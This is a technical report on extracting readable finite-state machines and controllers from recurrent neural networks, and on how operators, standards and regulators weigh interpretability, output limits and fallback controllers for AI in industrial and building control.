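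Weiss and colleagues tested this method on networks with 50 to 500 units per layer, trained to imitate random ten-state machines. Within 30 seconds, the method usually recovered a machine with 10 or 11 states, although one had 155. The recovered machines matched their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of random test sequences, some of them 1,000 symbols long. An older method, which divided the range of every hidden value in two, often produced more than 60,000 states and had not finished after 1,000 seconds.

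Counterexamples can also expose faults that ordinary tests miss. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. In less than two seconds, the search found a string without an @ sign that the network accepted, while random sampling found none of the network's errors in 400 seconds. The method then produced a machine with 134 states, whose answers matched the training data little better than chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small machine.

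Counting causes a different problem, because a finite-state machine needs a separate state for each number it can reach. When the researchers trained networks to check whether brackets were balanced, each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the machine, up to a final depth of eight. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) cites work showing that LSTMs can act as counters even with limited numerical precision. A controller that counts motor starts could therefore need a very long table, even though an engineer could describe its behavior in one sentence.

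### Rounding the state to a few values

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extracted finite-state machines from networks that play Atari games. They trained an extra network to compress the recurrent state into 64 or 128 values, each −1, 0 or 1, and reconstruct it. They did the same for the features extracted from the screen. They then inserted both compressors into the original network and, if the score fell, trained the compressed network further to imitate the original. Finally, they ran the game, listed every combination of values that occurred and merged those that behaved alike.

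The ranges in the table cover four compression settings.

| Game | Network's score | Extracted machine's score | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 |

In Pong, the action depended only on the current screen, so the network's memory was unnecessary. In Bowling, the network played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of the screen, and in Freeway it always moved up. If an operator learned this about a recurrent controller, a model without a recurrent state would be an obvious replacement.

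The Breakout machine scored at least 45 per cent lower than the network because it never pressed the fire button after clearing the first board, which the player must do to continue. This situation was rare in the data used to train the compressors. A restart after an emergency shutdown is similarly rare in a plant's records, so an extracted controller could match the network on almost every recorded day and still fail to restart the plant.

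The small number of states also makes the machines look easier to read than they are. In one version of the Pong machine, a neural network first converts each screen into one of ten symbols. The table shows which action follows each symbol but not what the symbol means. Koul and colleagues left interpreting the symbols for later work.

### Continuous sensor readings

Sensor readings can take any value in a range, so a table can't list them all. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) labels each rule with an interval instead. One rule might move a heating controller from "idle" to "warming" for any reading from 15 to 18 °C. The method builds a tree from recorded runs of the network and widens the intervals to include each new reading. It then merges states that have the same output and similar hidden values.

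On seven artificial languages of numbers between −10 and 10, the extracted machines had one to four states and matched the networks on all test sequences. But the researchers have to divide the inputs into classes first. In these languages the natural division was at zero, whereas an engineer may not know which temperatures a heating network treats differently, and the network may respond gradually, with no threshold. Slimi and colleagues acknowledge that a machine can accept sequences the network rejects if the intervals are too wide, or reject sequences the network accepts if too few runs were recorded.

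A robot controller can leave the continuous part to a neural network. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, learn a finite-state machine for the phases of a task, such as reaching and grasping. In one task, it returns to an earlier phase when an insertion fails. The machine supplies a rough action, and a neural network adds a correction:

$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \Delta a_t .$$

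With few demonstrations, this method outperformed leading end-to-end robot models by up to 27 per cent. The machine shows which phase the robot is in. But as with a network that sets a PID controller's gains, an engineer can predict the movement only if the correction has a limit. A language model named the phases from examples, so the names also need checking.

### Controllers that software can check

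A finite-state controller is a finite-state machine that chooses actions. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) extract such controllers from recurrent networks so that software can calculate how well the controllers perform. They use planning problems in which the controller has only partial information about its surroundings, but the researchers have a complete model of those surroundings.

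The software pairs each state of the controller with each state of the surroundings, then works out the probability of moving between pairs. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.80, fails for good with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads to another attempt. The overall probability of success $p$ satisfies

$$p = 0.80 + 0.15\,p ,$$

so $p$ is about 0.94. A recurrent network's state can take far too many values for this calculation, so Hudák and colleagues estimated its performance from 512 simulated runs. In this example, such an estimate would typically be off by about one percentage point. Rare events are a greater concern. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 runs, there is a 60 per cent chance that 512 runs will not include it.

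The extracted controllers in the table all have three memory states. Higher values are better, and the last three rows give probabilities of success.

| Problem | Network (simulated) | Controller (calculated) | Possible observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8.86 | 8.54 | 22 |
| Rocks | −48.17 | −48.70 | 2,700 |
| Drone | 0.61 | 0.58 | 889 |
| Interception | 1.00 | 0.99 | 21,000 |
| Evasion | 0.85 | 0.84 | 158,000 |

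The losses are small, but a controller that software can check may still be too large for a person to read, because its rules depend on both the memory state and the observation. The maze controller needs 66 entries, which a person could read in a few minutes, while the evasion controller needs up to 474,000.

The losses grew when one controller had to work in many versions of the same problem. In one such case, the network regained its performance when Hudák and colleagues removed the restriction to a few memory states, so the restriction had caused the loss. The calculated values are also exact only for the model of the surroundings. To check a heating controller this way, an engineer would first need a model of how the room responds, including how its walls store heat.

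### Short programs and small networks

A finite-state machine is a clumsy way to describe gradual memory. Consider the moving average of heater power used earlier for the heat in the walls. If we store it to the nearest 0.1 kW and run the heater at 2 kW, the first update raises it from 0 to 0.02, which rounds back to 0, so it never rises at all. To reach 1.9 kW, the machine needs steps smaller than 0.002 kW, or about 1,000 states. A short program can store both this average and the position of the valve:

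```
if alarm: valve_closed = 1
if reset: valve_closed = 0
m = 0.99 * m + 0.01 * heater
```

Software can extract a program like this by searching for one whose outputs match the network's on recorded sequences. The number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length, so an engineer has to restrict the search to a few building blocks, such as averages and conditions. Researchers have extracted programs less often than decision trees or graphs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists five works that imitate an opaque controller with a readable program, compared with 17 that use decision trees and nine that use graphs.

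Another option is to make the recurrent network small from the start. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner and colleagues (2020) steered a car with 19 neurons and 253 connections. An engineer can plot the activity of all 19 neurons during a drive, which would be much harder with thousands of units. However, a larger convolutional network first turns the camera image into 32 features, and the recurrent network's small size doesn't make those features easier to interpret.

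Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, designed recurrent networks whose parameters resemble a transition table. One version has a separate matrix for each input symbol $x_t$ and updates its state by

$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1} .$$

The entries of $h_t$ are shares that add up to 1, and each column of a matrix gives the probabilities of moving from one state to the others. For the pump, training might produce this matrix for a step without a press:

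$$A[0] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.03 \\ 0.01 & 0.97 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The first column is for "off" and the second for "on". The largest entry in each column gives the same rule as the table for the parity task, which is that the pump stays as it is without a press.

### When the machine and the network disagree

The extracted rule is correct, but the network does not follow it for long. Suppose the state is entirely "on" after a press and nobody touches the button again. The share of "on" after $n$ steps is

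$$p_n = 0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.96^n ,$$

which falls below one half at the 27th step. The network then reports that the pump is off, while the two-state machine still correctly reports that it is on. A test on sequences of up to 20 steps would show perfect fidelity. Fixed-point analysis would have given a warning, since the matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.96 and so a time constant of about 25 steps.

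A longer test would catch this error, but Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient test length for every pair of controllers that read and write on an unlimited grid. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) reports that no algorithm can decide in general whether an idealised recurrent network matches a given finite-state machine, and that even checking all sequences up to a fixed length can take exponential time.

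Real networks have limited precision, so the question can be answered in principle, but the number of possible states usually makes this impractical. The 64-unit LSTM for the heated room has 128 numbers in its recurrent state, which at 32 bits each allow up to $2^{4096}$ states.

A proof about an extracted machine can carry over to the network under extra conditions. For the networks with probability columns, Papazov and colleagues require

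$$\mu > \varepsilon + 2\rho .$$

Here $\mu$ is the smallest lead the correct action has over any other when the state is exactly right, $\varepsilon$ is the furthest the state can drift from its correct value, and $\rho$ is the largest rounding error in a score. With a lead of 0.5, a drift of at most 0.1 and a rounding error of 0.001, the network always chooses the same action as the machine. In the pump example, the drift keeps growing until the condition no longer holds.

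The researchers proved that eight extracted controllers perform their tasks (addition, multiplication and running arbitrary programs) correctly for inputs of any length. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the researchers checked them. For the original networks, the result still depends on assumptions such as a permanent limit on drift, which the researchers support with tests but do not prove. In the tests, some networks trained on numbers of up to three digits added 5,000-digit numbers in about 50 million consecutive correct steps. But the researchers also constructed a faulty controller, with 14 states instead of the correct 11, that handles all binary additions of up to three digits correctly and stops too early on longer ones.

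### Deploying the extracted controller or keeping the network

An operator who deploys the extracted controller no longer has to show that it matches the network. The controller's rules are the explanation, and any proof about them applies directly. The operator can then judge the controller by how well it performs in the loop. Switching would not reduce performance in Pong or Bowling, but few operators would accept the loss in Breakout. In the drone problem, the probability of success would fall from about 61 to 58 per cent, which an operator might accept in return for a calculated result.

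The network can be worth training even if it never controls anything, because a controller can be extracted from it. Hudák and colleagues extracted controllers from networks that did better than those from a leading planning program on five of seven problems. The planner did better on the rocks problem and slightly better in the maze.

If the operator keeps the network, the extracted machine is a post hoc explanation, and it must also match the network outside ordinary conditions. If the two agree on 99.9 per cent of decisions in a loop that runs every five minutes, they will disagree about once every three and a half days, and those disagreements might include the emergencies for which the operator most wanted an explanation. Tests should therefore include restarts, sensor faults and long periods without change.

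The operator could also run both and compare their actions. If the machine's action always replaced the network's when they differed, the machine would in effect be the controller, and the network would only add an alarm. To benefit from the network's extra accuracy, the loop has to use some actions that differ from the machine's. For a heater, an engineer could let the network's setting differ from the machine's by at most 0.2 kW. A proof that the room stays safe would then have to cover every setting within that range, but would not depend on how the network computed its setting.

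## How operators and regulators weigh the choice

Official rules and guidance for control systems generally let operators use a recurrent network. Some documents call for interpretable outputs, but most of the protection comes from testing, limits and the ability to switch the model off. An operator who chooses an opaque model therefore needs a plant that stays safe when the model is wrong, and has to pay for any extra time it takes to find the cause of a fault.

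### Guidance for plant operators

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA, Australia's cyber agency and seven other bodies treat lack of explainability as a separate risk, because engineers who can't follow a model's decisions have more trouble correcting its errors and auditing it. The agencies list longer recovery, harder troubleshooting, lower availability and risks to physical safety as possible effects on the plant, but give no figures.

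The agencies advise operators to explore, "where possible", either interpretable models or tools that make a model's decisions easier to understand. They call it an open question whether explanation techniques are adequate for such plants. Attribution methods have had mixed results in tests with known answers, which supports the agencies' caution. A short linear model doesn't need these techniques, because its weights already explain its output. The agencies also suggest checking whether an established technology would do the job before buying a more complex one.

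Most of the other advice to operators applies to any model. They should set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, log the model's inputs and outputs, and make sure that staff can still run the plant without the model. They should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a monitor checks a pump every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of checks. It would raise about 105 false alarms a year. If the pump had five real faults in that year and the monitor caught them all, fewer than one alarm in twenty would be real. An interpretable monitor with the same error rates would interrupt operators just as often, although they might dismiss each false alarm sooner.

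The guidance is voluntary and doesn't change any legal duty.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. They will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

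Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its operators to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, override it and stop it. Under Article 15, the system must be suitably accurate and robust, and backup plans are one way to make it robust. The 2026 regulation left all three articles unchanged.

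None of these articles specifies a type of model. Interpreting an output is easier than tracing how the model computed it. A caretaker using a forecast of 20.2 °C may need to know the model's typical error and the conditions in which it is unreliable. A supplier can provide both for a recurrent network. Nobody yet knows whether this information will satisfy the authorities, because they have not begun to enforce these duties.

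The new regulation also clarifies that AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as performance optimisation or convenience, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The high-risk rules would therefore not normally apply to a program that reduces a building's heating bill, but they probably would apply to one that decides when a gas boiler must shut down. A heating controller whose mistakes a separate cut-out would normally catch is harder to classify, because its failure endangers people only if the cut-out fails too.

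The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to the group of products regulated mainly by their own safety laws. The regulation also requires lawmakers to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in certain aviation rules on AI safety components. Transparency and human oversight requirements will therefore apply to aircraft operators through aviation law.

### Functional safety standards

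Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly, such as a cut-out that stops an overheating heater. *IEC 61508* is its basic international standard. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) describes the usual process, in which engineers identify dangerous situations and assess the risk of each. In the most dangerous cases, they use extra methods to avoid design errors and show that random faults stay below a maximum permitted probability.

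This process is hard to apply to a trained network, whose behaviour comes from data instead of a written specification. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC address the problem in a technical report, TR 5469, published in January 2024. According to its final draft, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the mature functional safety standards did not yet cover AI, and some explicitly prohibited it.

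The report classifies AI partly by its role. The table adds an invented example for each level.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the heated room |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | Decides when to cut the heater's power |
| A2 | Works in the safety system without making its decisions | Looks for faults in the cut-out's sensor |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system | Suggests a temperature for the cut-out |
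| C | Stays outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | Sets the heater's power |
| D | Stays outside and cannot affect it | Predicts next month's bill |

The draft also sorts AI technologies into three classes. Engineers can develop and review a class I technology fully with existing standards, a class II technology only partly, and a class III technology not at all. A short linear model based on known physics is the easiest to place in class I. According to the draft, a well-understood scientific relationship can give a transparent and sufficiently complete model, which engineers can show to be compatible with the safety requirements. Interpretability therefore helps most at level A, where the model itself has to pass the safety assessment.

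*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies this scheme to a model that helps operators understand how leaking hydrogen is spreading. The researchers assign the AI to level D because an independent emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic. Level C seems more accurate, because good or bad advice can change how often the shutdown system has to act, and ISO/IEC give a change in that rate as their example of level C.

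Suppose the heated room's cut-out fails one in every hundred times it has to act. If the heating controller lets the room overheat once a year, the cut-out will fail to stop it about once a century. If the controller lets the room overheat ten times a year, the same cut-out will fail about once a decade.

TR 5469 offers guidance and is not binding on its own. Its successor, TS 22440, was still under development in October 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope of TS 22440 includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI.

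Some road-vehicle standards go further on explanation. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi et al. (2026) examined four safety publications that apply to automated driving. One of them, *ISO/PAS 8800* from 2024, treats explainability as a safety-related property and lists ways to analyse causes and effects. But the publications describe the results engineers must achieve, not the methods, so Priyadershi et al. had to judge what kind of explanation would be enough. Standards like these normally bind a company only when a law or contract refers to them.

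Engineers can also keep the network out of the running controller. In *Safe and Trustful AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, Schöning and Pfisterer (2023) suggest training a network on recorded data to choose a PID controller's three gains, which then stay fixed. Engineers can assess the finished controller in the usual way, even if the network is opaque. This advantage disappears if the network keeps changing the gains during operation. Regular retraining causes a similar problem because the model gradually moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

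### Running an opaque model inside limits

The simplest protection is a limit on the output. If the network proposes a heater power $n_t$, the control system applies

$$u_t = \min\bigl(u_{\max},\ \max(u_{\min},\, n_t)\bigr) .$$

With limits of 0 and 2 kW, a proposal of 2.6 kW becomes 2 kW and a proposal of −0.3 kW becomes 0. The limits hold for every input, including ones that never occurred in training, and an engineer can verify this by reading one line of code. Meta similarly caps how fast its autoscaler can remove servers.

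Limiting the power does not guarantee a safe temperature, because even 2 kW can overheat the room if the heater runs for long enough. An independent check therefore has to monitor the temperature and act early enough. Suppose the room must never exceed 25 °C. At full power it warms by up to 0.5 degrees between readings, and the hot radiator adds another 0.6 degrees after the power goes off. The check must cut the power at

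$$25 - 0.5 - 0.6 = 23.9\ \text{°C} .$$

If the check acted only at a reading of 25 °C, the room could reach 26.1 °C. The check also needs its own thermometer, because a shared sensor stuck at 20 °C would give both the network and the check a false reading.

A simple fallback controller then takes over, such as a thermostat that turns the heater on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C. The thermostat wastes some energy, but an engineer can test it thoroughly. Operators also need a rule for returning control to the network, for example after the room has stayed below 22 °C for an hour. Without one, control could switch back and forth all day.

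### Safeguards and savings in Google's data centres

Google uses several such layers for the neural networks that cool its data centres. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards, none of which explains the networks' decisions. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. The best remaining action must still meet the safety constraints and pass the local check described earlier. Google also keeps the cloud system in constant contact with the plant and monitors the constraints continuously. If the AI violates one, control moves smoothly to a neutral state. Staff can override the AI or return to the site's ordinary rules at any time.

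The efficiency improvement grew from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. Google measured it as the electricity used per unit of cooling, relative to the plants' past performance. Google could probably have saved more, but it kept the system within a narrow operating range for safety. A comparison with past performance can include the effects of weather or new equipment, so the networks may not account for the full 30 per cent. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI cooling are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save.

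*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a better-controlled test of a similar system at a university and in a complex with shops, homes and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and the existing rule-based controller alternated, usually daily. The researchers left out the first two hours after each change and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The AI used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept sensor readings within their limits about as well as the rules did. The researchers had improved the existing rules before the trial, so savings over a typical building's rules might be larger.

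The system rejects any action that might take a reading past its limit $L$, according to the test

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > L .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average prediction from a group of networks, $\sigma$ is the spread of their predictions, and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the system is. Suppose the cooling water must stay below 8.5 °C. If the networks predict 8.0 °C on average with a spread of 0.3 °C, and $\alpha$ is 2, the cautious estimate is 8.6 °C, so the system rejects an action it would have accepted based on the average alone.

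These networks had no recurrent state, so the trial supports using opaque models within limits but doesn't show any benefit from recurrence. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out that the trial consisted of two field experiments, much less than a broad, lasting deployment.

*Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a predictive controller that learned a linear model of a large commercial data centre and used this interpretable model to set fan speeds and water flow. The controller cooled the server floors safely and at reasonable cost, so automatic cooling doesn't require a neural network. However, tests of both approaches at the same site are hard to find.

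### Mistakes that limits miss

Early versions of the model in the building trial predicted energy use well but ignored the controller's actions, which made them useless for comparing actions. The existing rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the network could make good predictions from the other sensor readings. An output limit can't catch this fault, because a controller can choose badly among permitted actions. The spread between networks might not reveal it either, because if every network has learned to ignore the actions, their predictions will agree.

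Luo and colleagues found the fault by changing one action at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with the expected one. For example, the plant's records showed that two chillers used more energy than one at a cooling load of about 700 kW, but less at about 2,800 kW. A sound model should predict both effects. The team wrote a few dozen such relationships into automatic tests, and the combined score became their main criterion for deploying a new model. They accepted a higher prediction error if the model responded to actions more realistically. With a short linear model, an engineer could have noticed the fault from the near-zero weights on the actions.

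Limits also protect only against dangers somebody has thought of. The buildings' managers could easily say whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. The final list had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on sensor readings. Some conflicted, which the team discovered when the system had no permitted action left. Others were so strict that the existing controller broke them. A missing constraint is harder to discover, because the system keeps running normally until the danger occurs.

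Faulty sensors can weaken the limits. In the trial, thermometers drifted over time, and some readings jumped when technicians recalibrated them. If the thermometer used for the heated room's independent check reads one degree too low, the check will cut the power at a true temperature of 24.9 °C instead of 23.9 °C, and the room could reach 26 °C. Comparing two thermometers would reveal this error unless both had drifted the same way.

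### What operators say

Sound surveys of plant operators on this choice are hard to find, and most published opinions come from companies describing their own systems. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator at Google, was impressed that the AI had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. "Rules don't get better over time, but AI does," he told Gamble and Gao. He was judging the system by its results rather than by how readable its networks were, but one quotation chosen by the company is weak evidence of what operators in general think.

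The developers in the building trial made the goal easier to understand and left the networks opaque. The usual method in this field gives later energy use less weight than earlier use, but Luo and colleagues used the average over a fixed period, partly because facility managers would find it easier to understand. Google's Autopilot team went further and required the limits themselves to be explainable to the engineers who owned the jobs. These choices suggest that operators want to understand some part of the system, but not that they all need to read the model's weights.

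### The cost of slower diagnosis

Suppose that a recurrent model prevents one more failure a year than a linear model, and that each failure costs 500,000 dollars. Either model has four faults a year, but a fault in the recurrent model takes $h$ hours longer to diagnose, at a cost of 10,000 dollars an hour. The recurrent model's yearly advantage in dollars is

$$500{,}000 - 4 \times 10{,}000 \times h ,$$

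which reaches zero at 12.5 extra hours per fault. With 8 extra hours, the operator gains 180,000 dollars a year from the recurrent model. With 20, the operator loses 300,000. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Change to the assumptions | Break-even, extra hours per fault |
|---|---|
| No change | 12.5 |
| The model prevents one extra failure every two years | 6.25 |
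| Eight faults a year | 6.25 |
| Both of these changes | 3.1 |
| Each hour costs 25,000 dollars | 5 |
| Three extra needless stops a year, at 80,000 dollars each | 6.5 |
| A fallback controller cuts the hourly cost to 1,000 dollars | 125 |

The fallback controller makes the largest difference, because a slow diagnosis is much less expensive if the plant can keep running a little less efficiently while engineers look for the fault. During that time, the plant loses the recurrent model's extra protection. At 125 hours per fault, the model would be out of service for 500 hours a year, or nearly 6 per cent of the time. Counting the lost protection lowers the break-even point to about 118 hours per fault. An operator considering an opaque model might therefore benefit more from a good fallback than from a better explanation tool.

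The calculation has to use the average delay, which a few very difficult faults can greatly increase. If three faults take two extra hours each and a fourth takes 60, the delays total 66 hours and cost 660,000 dollars. The operator would then lose money by using the recurrent model, even though the typical delay is two hours.

The recurrent model's benefit is also hard to estimate. Even if the linear model would allow an average of one extra failure a year, about 37 per cent of years would have none, assuming the failures occur independently. One year without failures under the recurrent model is therefore little evidence that it prevented any. If a failure could injure people, the operator has to make the plant acceptably safe with either model before comparing costs.

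Diagnosis time is easier to measure. An operator could introduce known faults, such as two swapped sensors or a temperature in the wrong unit, into test copies of both models and time how long engineers take to find each one. The difference may be small for some faults, since a broken sensor can be equally easy to find with either model.
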